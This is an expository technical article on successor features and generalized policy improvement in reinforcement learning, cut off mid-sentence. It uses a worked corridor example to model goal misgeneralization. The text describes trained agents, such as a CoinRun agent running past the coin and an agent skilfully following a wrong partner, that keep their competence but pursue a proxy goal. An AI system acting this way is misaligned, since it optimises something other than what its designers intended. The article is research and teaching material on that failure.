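# Successor features as a model of transferable competence with a misidentified goal

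## Background: values, successor features and learned goals

Successor features are a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They split the value of a course of action into predictions about which features of the world it will bring about and weights that give the worth of each feature. Researchers devised the method so that a program could keep its predictions when its task changed. The split also provides a small model, solvable by hand, of a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains skilled in a new situation but applies the skill to the wrong goal.

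### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, as Murphy explains in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

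A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The transition probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment.

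Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at the far end of cell 5. A coin lies in cell 5. Entering the cell that holds the coin gives a reward of 1, and the walk ends when the agent enters cell 5. With γ = 0.9 and no discount on the first step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 on the second step and 0.81 on the third. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always steps right reaches the coin on its fourth step, so at the start the coin is worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

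That number is the value of cell 1 under the policy "always right". In general the value function of a policy assigns to each state the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The action-value function Q^π(s, a) gives the same sum when the agent first takes action a, even if π would have chosen another, and then follows π. In cell 2, stepping right has a value of 0.81. Stepping left and then turning round delays the coin by two steps, which lowers the value to 0.6561. If an agent has correct action values for π and takes the action with the highest value in every state, the resulting policy is never worse than π.

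Values also satisfy the Bellman equation, a consistency condition under which the value of acting now equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. The value of cell 1 is 0, the reward for entering the empty cell 2, plus 0.9 times 0.81, the value of cell 2. Most learning methods in the field gradually adjust stored values until this equation holds, which is called temporal-difference learning.

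### The successor representation

A stored value combines knowledge of where the agent will go with knowledge of what it will find there. If someone moves the coin to cell 3, every value above is out of date even though the corridor is the same, and an agent that stored only values must relearn them.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed a way of describing states that keeps the two apart. Two states should count as similar, Dayan argued, to the extent that similar states follow them, and temporal-difference learning can itself produce such a description. The result is the successor representation: for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a given policy. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of the idea in computing and neuroscience, write it as a matrix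 M^π whose entry for a starting state s and a later state s̃ is

M^π(s, s̃) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃) ], starting from s₀ = s,

where the term 1(…) equals one when the agent enters s̃ at that step and zero otherwise. For "always right" in the corridor, the matrix looks like this, with the values for two positions of the coin alongside.

| From cell | Visits to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | Value, coin in 5 | Value, coin in 3 |
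|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both value columns come from the same matrix, M. Each value is the sum, across one row of M, of the expected visits to each cell multiplied by the reward in that cell. In matrix form, this is V = MR, where R is the vector of rewards. When the coin moves, only R changes, so one multiplication gives the new values without further experience.

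The matrix can also be computed directly from the dynamics. If T holds the one-step transition probabilities under the policy, then M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …, which sums to T(I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Some authors use a different convention, (I − γT)⁻¹, which also counts the present state as a visit and equals I + γM.

Simulations in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) show both the strength of the method and its limit. The agent first wandered through a maze at random and learned the matrix of expected visits. The researchers then repeatedly placed it at one rewarded spot, so that it learned about the reward without ever walking a path towards it. When it was returned to the start, its values immediately traced the shortest route. In a second test, the researchers blocked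 a passage and let the agent discover the block only from the neighbouring cell. The agent failed this test because the matrix rows for cells further back still predicted visits beyond the barrier. From the start, it would have headed straight for the blocked passage.

So the successor representation adapts immediately to new rewards but poorly to new dynamics. It also depends on the policy, as the last column of the table shows. When the coin is in cell 3, the value of cell 4 is 0, even though the coin is one step to the left, because the policy only steps right. An agent therefore needs predictions for several policies, and generalized policy improvement is the rule for choosing among them.

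### From states to features

A table with an entry for every pair of states soon becomes too large, and in a continuous world it cannot exist at all. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states by features. A feature vector φ describes each transition by a fixed list of numbers, and the expected reward is the inner product of those numbers with a vector of reward weights w:

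r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Two features are enough for the corridor. The coin feature equals 1 when the agent enters the cell that holds the coin, and the wall feature equals 1 when it enters cell 5, next to the end wall. Since only the coin gives reward, the true weights are w = (1, 0).

Barreto and colleagues point out that this form can represent any reward function in principle, because the reward itself could be one of the features. But once the features are fixed, no w exactly reproduces a reward that depends on something missing from them. Carvalho and colleagues note that many methods for learning features from data do not guarantee the linear relation, and that designers usually add a training penalty to bring it about.

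Given the linear form, the main result takes three lines. Write φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the features met on successive steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Then

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The second line replaces each reward with φ · w. The third moves w outside the sum and the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step. Both steps are exact. The remaining vector, ψ^π(s, a), contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature. If every state has its own feature, ψ reduces to the successor representation.

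In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, an agent that starts in cell 1 and follows "always right" meets both features on its fourth step, so ψ = (0.729, 0.729). Taking the dot product with w = (1, 0) recovers the value of 0.729.

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation of their own:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

This is the equation for values with the features in place of the reward. From cell 1, it gives (0, 0) for the empty cell 2 plus 0.9 times (0.81, 0.81), which is (0.729, 0.729), as before. Barreto and colleagues observe that any method that learns values can therefore, in principle, learn ψ one feature at a time.

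An agent estimates the weights w by ordinary regression of rewards on features. It needs only recorded transitions, without rewards, to estimate the successor features ψ. The agent may therefore have plenty of data for one estimate and very little for the other, and an error in one does not necessarily cause an error in the other.

The successor features ψ predict which features a policy leads to, how soon and how reliably, given the layout of the environment, while the weights w specify how much each feature is worth. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, the worth of water and food to an animal changes as it becomes thirsty or hungry, but the way to the river stays the same. However, ψ belongs to a policy, and an agent usually acquires a policy by pursuing some reward, so the policies it has predictions for reflect its earlier goals. An agent that never learned to walk left has no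 ψ for walking left, and changing w will not provide one.

Current research uses this division. Behavioural foundation models are agents trained without rewards to have a policy for every weight vector, and they are later given a task as one of these vectors. Many build on successor features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that improves the task vector without changing the learned features, predictions or policy.

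### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in an environment that differs from its training environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. In their best-known example, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still cleared the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

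An agent that loses its skill behaves differently from one that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully avoided every obstacle while following that partner, and was penalised repeatedly. The second outcome was worse, because the agent's score fell far below zero, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores about 0 or 1.

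The reward in that experiment was correct. The agent had earned reward only for the right order, and during the test it could observe the penalties as it received them, yet it scored badly on the same reward it was trained with. This failure differs from specification gaming, where the agent scores well on a flawed reward by doing something the designers did not intend.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true one in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In such a situation, the reward can be entirely correct and still give no signal against pursuing the proxy. The corridor with the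 coin in cell 5 is non-distinguishing because the shortest way to the coin is also the shortest way to the wall.

None of these definitions requires a goal inside the agent. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour amount to doing some other task well, and that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little further tuning. Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test that compares how probable the observed behaviour is under policies that pursue some reward with how probable it is under arbitrary policies, averaged over many candidates of each kind. In a small gridworld, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and lost its way. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly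 becomes intractable in larger environments.

### From the algebra to trained networks

Langosco and colleagues remark that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function. Successor features express this correspondence as an equation, in which ψ represents the skill and the fitted weights ŵ, the agent's estimate of w, represent the goal. In goal misgeneralization, ψ is accurate but ŵ is not, and replacing ŵ with w would be enough to restore the right behaviour. The corridor example suggests when training might produce this combination. There, ψ = (0.729, 0.729), so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same value, and rewards from the corridor cannot distinguish them.

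All this is exact for an agent that computes ψ · ŵ. Most trained networks are not designed to do this. They map images or text to actions through millions of parameters, and the idea that anything inside them, or even in their behaviour, divides along these lines is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

Some behavioural evidence favours treating an object's worth as linear in its features. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then recorded which of two objects each agent went for in new mazes. A linear model with ten weights predicted these choices from the training history better than the alternatives they tried, including one that allowed features to interact, even though the networks had 4.8 million parameters. The result is encouraging for the w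 half of the split, but it comes from one architecture, one kind of maze, and objects that the experimenters had built from separable features. It also covers only the agents' choices, not how the networks produce them.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained in mazes with cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, out of 128 at one layer, that tracked the cheese's location. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from another maze changed the agent's most likely move at a decision point in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Editing the channels redirected the agent only partly, and less well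 than moving the cheese did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

They also found that the agent's choice depended on how far away the cheese was. Fixed weights are compatible with this, because discounting makes an agent that values both cheese and corner prefer whichever is near enough, without any change in w. But straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, and it should be irrelevant when a wall separates the agent from the cheese. Either the weights in this network vary with what is in view, or its predictions of where the agent's steps lead are inaccurate. The successor-feature model treats these as separate faults, but they may be hard to tell apart in a trained network.

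## Building the model and reusing its skills

With the coin in cell 5, the coin and the end wall are always in the same place. A model of goal misgeneralization also needs a situation in which they are in different places, so the coin can now be in either cell 1 or cell 5. The agent starts in cell 2, 3 or 4, and an episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. The moves, the two features and the true weights, (1, 0), are unchanged.

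### The coin's position as part of the state

A single coin feature is useful here because it treats reaching the coin as the same goal in every layout, since the reward weights stay at (1, 0) wherever the coin lies. If every cell had its own feature, as in the successor representation, moving the coin would shift the reward from one cell's feature to another's, which would change the weights and make each layout a different goal.

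The model works only if the state includes the coin's position. If the state were just the cell number, entering cell 1 would sometimes give a coin feature of 1 and sometimes 0, so the feature function would change whenever the coin moved. Barreto and colleagues warn that stored successor features become out of date when the features change significantly. Each state is therefore a pair, such as "agent in cell 3, coin in cell 1", and no action changes the second entry. Moving the coin between episodes then changes only the starting state of the decision process, not its dynamics or features.

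Barreto and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale in an experiment with 12 objects that the agent could pick up. Each object could be present or gone, so the state had to distinguish 2¹² (4,096) combinations of objects in addition to the agent's position.

### Experience data and labelled data

The agent estimates ψ from experience data, which record transitions and their features without rewards. It then fits ŵ to labelled data, which pair features with rewards. Everything that follows depends on the assumption that the experience data include episodes with the coin at either end, while the labelled data come only from episodes with the coin in cell 5.

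Because the agent has walked the corridor with the coin in cell 1, it can correctly predict where each policy leads in that layout. But it has never received a reward there, so nothing in its data would correct a mistaken ŵ. If the experience data were as narrow as the labelled data, ψ might also be wrong in that layout, and a failure there could come from a lack of skill.

The agent can learn ψ from very little data. Suppose the records contain a step from cell 2 to cell 1 and another from cell 3 to cell 2, both with the coin in cell 1. The first step ends the episode at the coin, so ψ for stepping left from cell 2 is (1, 0). The Bellman equation for successor features then gives (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0) for stepping left from cell 3 and continuing left. Barreto and colleagues note that an agent can learn ψ for one policy from data that another policy produced, so a random walk through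 the corridor would be enough.

Some current methods separate the two kinds of data as assumed here. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) adopts a definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning in which the agent first builds a compact representation of its environment from reward-free transitions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a procedure in which the agent later infers its task from a separate labelled dataset, by linear regression of rewards on features. The reward-free dataset can be much more varied than the labelled one.

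Other agents learn both parts from a single stream of experience. The algorithm in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) updates the reward model and the successor features on the same batch of transitions. The CoinRun agent also had only one stream, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. Its skill on levels where the coin had been moved must have come from the network's ability to generalize, which the corridor model assumes but does not explain.

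We also assume that the agent already has two policies, "always left" and "always right". Each pair below gives one policy's successor features, with the coin feature first and the wall feature second.

| Start cell | Coin in 1, always left | Coin in 1, always right | Coin in 5, always left | Coin in 5, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.81) | (0, 0) | (0.81, 0.81) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) |
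| 4 | (0.81, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

When the coin is in cell 5, the two entries in every pair are equal. When it is in cell 1, each policy reaches one feature and misses the other, so the weights determine which policy is better. With the true weights (1, 0), "always left" is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from the three cells, and "always right" is worth 0 from each.

### Generalized policy improvement

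An agent with several stored policies could simply follow whichever has the highest value from its starting cell. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) does better by comparing the policies again at every step. In each state s, it takes the action

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w

For each pair of an available action and a stored policy πᵢ, the agent works out the result of taking that action now and then following πᵢ. It then takes the action from the pair with the best result.

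Suppose a new task weights the coin and the wall equally, at (0.5, 0.5), and the coin lies in cell 1. From cell 2, stepping left reaches the coin at once and is worth 0.5. Stepping right is worth at most 0.405, because under either stored policy the agent then needs two more steps to reach an end. The other cells work the same way.

| Cell | Best value after a step left | Best value after a step right | GPI's action | Value of GPI | Value of always left | Value of always right |
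|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.405 | left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | either | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.5 | right | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.5 |

Under GPI, the agent walks to the nearer end. It never does worse than it would by following either stored policy, and it does better than "always left" from cell 4 and "always right" from cell 2.

In this short corridor, ordinary policy improvement starting from "always left" alone would find the same behaviour, because one step right from cell 4 ends the episode. A longer corridor of seven cells shows the advantage of storing both policies. From cell 5 of that corridor, an agent that stores only "always left" expects 0.3645 from walking left and 0.295 from taking one step right and then walking left, so it walks left. An agent that also stores "always right" expects 0.45 from walking right, so it walks right.

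GPI can also produce behaviour that neither stored policy contains. If both ends of the five cells are harmful, with weights (−1, −1), both stored policies lead straight to harm. But from cell 2, a step left has a value of −1, while a step right has a value of −0.81 because it delays the harm, so GPI steps right. From cell 4 it steps left for the same reason. The agent therefore moves back and forth between the inner cells forever and never reaches the harm.

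Barreto and colleagues prove a general guarantee that allows for errors in the stored values. Let Qᵢ be the true action values of stored policy πᵢ, and let Q̃ᵢ be the agent's estimates, with an error of at most ε for every state, action and policy. If π is the GPI policy that the agent computes from these estimates, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

For the proof, write Q_max for the largest of the true values Qᵢ at each state and action, and Q̃_max for the largest of the estimates. These differ by at most ε, because each estimate does. Define an operation T that takes any table f of action values and looks one step ahead under π:

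(Tf)(s, a) = E[ r + γf(s′, π(s′)) ]

T has three standard properties. If T is applied repeatedly to any table, the results converge to Q^π. If one table is at least as large as another in every entry, applying T to both preserves this order. Adding a constant c to every entry of a table before applying T adds γc to every entry of the result.

Now apply T once to Q̃_max. Since π always picks the action with the highest Q̃_max,

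(TQ̃_max)(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q̃_max(s′, b) ]

≥ E[ r + γ max_b Q_max(s′, b) ] − γε

≥ E[ r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ] − γε

= Qᵢ(s, a) − γε

The second line replaces the estimates with true values and subtracts γε, which is ε discounted by one step. The third holds because the maximum over all actions and policies is at least the value of the action πᵢ would take. The last line is the Bellman equation for πᵢ. Since this holds for every i, TQ̃_max is at least Q_max − γε, which is at least Q̃_max − (1 + γ)ε.

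One application of T therefore lowers the table by at most (1 + γ)ε. By the second and third properties, the next application lowers it by at most γ times that amount, the one after by γ² times, and so on. The total is (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), which gives

Q^π ≥ Q̃_max − (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ)

Going from Q̃_max back to Q_max costs one more ε, and the two costs add up to 2ε/(1 − γ). This completes the proof.

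With exact values, ε = 0 and the GPI policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. With γ = 0.9, the factor 2/(1 − γ) is 20, so the guarantee weakens quickly as errors grow. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the example with weights (0.5, 0.5), the better action in cells 2 and 4 is worth 0.095 more than the other, so errors below 0.0475 cannot change the agent's choice there, and in cell 3 both choices are equally good. Such errors therefore cause no loss, although the theorem allows for a loss of up to 0.95.

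Because GPI takes a maximum over the estimated values of the stored policies, a policy whose value the agent overestimates may determine the action. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues therefore kept updating the successor features of whichever stored policy had the highest estimated value.

### A bound on the loss in a new task

The GPI theorem compares the agent with its own stored policies, which may all be bad at the new task. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy. Suppose that each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for some earlier task with weights wⱼ, and that the new task has weights w. Barreto and colleagues show that the GPI policy π satisfies

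Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where Q* is the optimal action value in the new task.

The term minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task's weights to those of the nearest task the agent has already solved. Multiplying it by φ_max, the length of the longest feature vector any transition can produce, gives the largest possible difference in reward on one step. The error ε is the same as before. The factor 2/(1 − γ) accounts for small differences adding up over a long future.

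The proof starts from the nearest solved task, j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rewards of the new task and task j differ by at most δ = φ_max · ‖w − wⱼ‖ on any step. The discounted sum of these differences is at most δ/(1 − γ). This bounds both the difference between the two tasks' optimal values and the difference between the values of πⱼ in the two tasks, so πⱼ falls short of the optimal value in the new task by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). By the GPI theorem, π does at least as well as πⱼ, apart from the error term.

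In the corridor, the bound is far too loose to give a useful estimate of the loss. With the coin in cell 1, "always left" is optimal for weights (1, 0) and "always right" for (0, 1), and the longest feature vector has length 1. The new weights (0.5, 0.5) lie at a distance of 0.707 from both, so the bound allows a loss of about 14. No policy could lose more than 0.5 in this task, and GPI loses nothing. The theorem is more useful qualitatively, since it implies that the agent should do well on tasks close to ones it has solved. It also suggests managing memory by storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already stored, as Barreto and colleagues propose.

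The error ε in the bound includes mistakes in the fitted weights ŵ as well as in ψ, because the agent's estimates are products of the two. If ŵ is badly wrong, ε is large and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about reward, however good the predictions are. But one can also apply the theorem to the task that ŵ defines, where only errors in ψ count towards ε. The theorem then limits the competence gap, which is the shortfall measured by the agent's own fitted weights, rather than regret, which is measured by the true weights. An agent may therefore have a strong guarantee of competence but no useful guarantee that it is pursuing the right goal.

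### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent moved through four connected rooms, picking up objects on its way to a goal region. The objects belonged to three classes, and the reward for each class changed to a new random value between −1 and 1 every 20,000 transitions, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The agent faced 250 tasks in sequence and received a signal whenever the task changed.

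The comparison methods were Q-learning, which learned every task from scratch, and probabilistic policy reuse, which kept all its old policies and sometimes followed one of them. Policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning. Successor features with GPI earned more than twice the average return of policy reuse, both when the researchers supplied features that predicted the rewards exactly and when the agent learned its features from the first 20 tasks.

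To find the source of the gain, the researchers switched GPI off, so the agent carried forward only its latest successor features. It still started ahead of policy reuse, but the two eventually performed equally well, while the agent with GPI stayed ahead. Splitting value into ψ and w therefore helped early on, but most of the lasting benefit came from combining many stored policies.

In another test, closer to the corridor case, the researchers added 15 objects from six further classes that never gave any reward, so the agent had to predict features irrelevant to its task. Performance fell, but only gradually. The agent could learn that these objects were worthless because they lay in separate places in the four rooms, where it could meet them without getting a reward. The corridor's end wall is also an irrelevant feature, but in the labelled data it never occurs without the coin.

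The second environment was a simulated robotic arm with two joints, which had to move its tip to one of 12 targets. The agents trained on only four of them. As the agent with successor features practised one target, its performance also improved on all the others, including the eight on which it never trained. This is good evidence that ψ can be reused, but it shows less about learning a goal. The features measured closeness to all 12 targets, so the agent was learning predictions about the test targets throughout. The environment also supplied the correct weight vector w for each task, so the experiment did not test fitting w, and the agent never had to infer which target it should reach.

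### Rewards outside the features, and the choice of features

The GPI theorem holds for any rewards, but the transfer bound assumes that the agent's features can express the reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, removed this restriction. Let r be the true reward function, let r̂ be the reward function with which the agent evaluates its policies, and let rⱼ be the reward functions of the tasks it has solved. The loss is then at most

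2/(1 − γ) · ( ‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε )

where ‖·‖ stands for the largest difference on any step. The new first term measures how far the true reward lies from the one the agent uses. Barreto and colleagues had in mind rewards that no choice of weights can reproduce, for which r̂ would be the closest approximation. But the inequality holds whatever the reason for the difference, and so it also covers an agent whose features are adequate and whose fitted weights are wrong.

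They tested the extended method in a three-dimensional room, which the agent saw only through first-person images of 84 × 84 pixels. The room held televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and four numbers specified the reward for each type. After training on a few base tasks, the agent could get a good policy for a new task almost at once by fitting only w. Agents that learned the new tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning took much longer, though on some tasks they eventually caught up or did better. The transferred policies also worked well when some objects had negative rewards, even though the base tasks had only positive rewards. The pacing agent in the corridor shows on a small scale how this is possible.

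In one variation, the researchers chose base tasks that could represent only rewards in which the third and fourth types of object were worth the same, then tested the agent on tasks in which their worth differed. Transfer suffered in some cases, but the effect was generally not strong. The features were the limitation in that experiment, since no weights on them could have told the two types apart. In the corridor, the features do distinguish the coin from the wall and the right weights exist, but there is no labelled data to pick them out.

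A designer supplied the corridor's two features. An agent that has to learn its features along with ψ can end up with useless ones, as *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proves. The usual training loss measures how far φ + γψ is from ψ. If the network outputs φ = 0.1 and ψ = 1 for every state, then with γ = 0.9 the loss is zero, even though the features carry no information. The paper's remedy is to train ψ through its predictions of reward, which a constant output cannot match. In the corridor, this would keep the features from collapsing to a constant. But if the agent learned its features only from rewards for coins at the wall, nothing in those data would favour separate features for the coin and the wall over a single feature for both.

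*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) mathematically derives the best features to use when future tasks are unknown. It covers three broad families of tasks: reaching a random state, collecting dense random rewards, and collecting a few rewards scattered at random. The same features are best for all three. Among reward functions of a given overall size, they are the ones for which the choice of action makes the most difference under some reference policy.

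In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, there is a more explicit formula for the best features. Let Δ = I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities under the reference policy. Then Δ⁻¹ is the successor representation, counting the present state as a visit. The best features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where the star marks the adjoint, which corresponds to running the process backwards in time. An eigenfunction is a pattern over the states that an operator rescales without changing its shape. Many researchers had instead used the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ*, known as Laplacian eigenfunctions. These generally differ from the best features, but are close enough that the result may explain why they work well in practice.

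Ollivier notes that the result holds only approximately, for agents that stay close to the reference policy, and comes without an algorithm for learning the features. Outside these three families, the best features also depend on the assumed tasks in less convenient ways. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows how to optimize features directly for an assumed distribution of tasks, and finds that some distributions lead to unexpectedly narrow features. Ollivier's features depend only on the dynamics and the reference policy, so they need not correspond to anything a designer cares about, such as a coin.

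### Limits of reuse

Successor features are specific to the policy for which the agent learned them, and a new goal may require a different policy. Lehnert and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a 10 × 10 grid, where the goal moved from corner to corner and the agent kept only one set of successor features. When the agent explored widely each time the goal moved, it needed about 35 steps per episode, compared with 99 for a standard method. When its rate of random exploration stayed fixed at 30%, it learned to reach the first corner but ran into the 200-step limit once the goal moved. It succeeded again only when the goal returned to near its first position. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that old successor features can serve only as a starting point for learning new ones.

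Their agent did not use GPI, which answers part of this objection by keeping several policies, though still a finite number. In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) proposed representing the successor features of all possible policies at once. In the corridor, starting from cell 3 with the coin in cell 1, the reachable pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0.9, 0) for walking left, (0, 0.9) for walking right and (0, 0) for pacing for ever. Given the whole set, an agent can read off the best policy for any weights. In larger problems the set becomes extremely complicated, and Brantley and colleagues computed it only for small environments with known dynamics.

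With a finite list of policies, performance on new tasks depends heavily on which policies are in it. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, point out that a guarantee to match the stored policies is of little use if those policies are weak. Barreto and colleagues (2018) give an example in which every base task has only negative rewards, so standing still is optimal in all of them. The features could still express any combination of rewards, but the agent would have stored only ways of standing still. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that has stored only a policy of pacing between cells 3 and 4 will predict no coin from either cell, whichever way it steps first. Even with the correct weights, GPI then has no basis for choosing to go left.

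Alver and Precup also identify conditions under which one policy per feature is enough. The dynamics must be deterministic, the agent must be able to reach each feature without triggering the others, and each stored policy must obtain its own feature and no other. GPI then earns the highest possible total reward for every choice of weights, but the result ignores discounting, so it doesn't guarantee the fastest route. An agent that starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 1 meets these conditions with the policies "always left" and "always right". If the coin is in cell 5, the agent cannot meet them, because every path to the coin also reaches the wall.

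Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) give a more general condition in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*. They prove that GPI is optimal for every weight vector if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, meaning that for each possible weight vector at least one of them is optimal. Their algorithm builds such a set by repeatedly training on the task where the stored policies might fall furthest short. In practice, GPI often needs fewer policies than the condition requires. In a small game where a submarine collects treasure under a time penalty, they found that GPI could reconstruct the complete set from three stored policies. Likewise, neither of the corridor's two policies is optimal for the weights (0.5, 0.5), for which walking to the nearer end is best, but GPI produces that behaviour from them.

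All of this assumes that the environment stays the same. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies fixed dynamics and a single decision maker as two premises behind reusing successor features. If someone blocks the passage between cells 2 and 3, the table still gives a coin value of 0.81 for walking left from cell 4, but the true value is now 0. Changing the weights cannot fix this, and behavioural foundation models built on successor features have the same weakness. When the dynamics keep changing, as in the settings of *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the agent must keep adapting both its features and its successor features, which can make learning unstable.

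*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for dynamics that vary in a known way, such as different amounts of friction. It gives the dynamics a separate weight vector from the one for rewards, so that an agent can adjust both for a new task. If the new dynamics differ from those under which a stored policy was learned, the adjusted prediction is exact only for the first step, so the transfer bound gains terms that grow with the mismatch and disappear when the dynamics are the same. In grid environments with unfamiliar combinations of rewards and dynamics, the agent's policy was accurate 93.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a standard method based on successor features. A version trained only on varied dynamics reached 91.3%, and one trained only on varied rewards reached 86.8%, so most of the improvement in these tests came from experience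 with different dynamics.

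## Fitting the reward weights when two features always occur together

The corridor agent can predict where its policies lead in every layout, but it must fit its reward weights to labelled data in which the coin is always next to the end wall.

Fitting the reward weights is a supervised learning problem, as Barreto and colleagues note. The agent looks for the weights ŵ that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ(r − φ · ŵ)², over the labelled steps. This is linear regression without an intercept.

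### The weights that fit the training data

The labelled data contain only two kinds of example. A step into cell 5 has features (1, 1) and reward 1, and a step into any other cell has features (0, 0) and reward 0. All weights predict a reward of 0 for (0, 0), so those steps don't constrain the weights. For (1, 1), the predicted reward is the coin weight plus the wall weight, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly. The true weights (1, 0) fit, but so do (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and even (−1, 2), which makes the coin a penalty.

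Regression has this problem whenever some features are linear combinations of others. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, points out that at least one feature then has a positive weight in one perfect fit and a negative weight in another, so the individual weights are generally impossible to interpret.

More generally, let the rows of a matrix Φ be the labelled feature vectors, and let r be the vector of rewards. Suppose Φŵ = r. If z is at right angles to every feature vector in the data, then Φz = 0, so Φ(ŵ + z) = r as well. The data therefore determine only the component of ŵ that lies in the span of the observed feature vectors. If there are d features and the observed vectors span m dimensions, d − m dimensions of ŵ remain free.

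In the corridor, d is 2 and m is 1. Any weights can be written as

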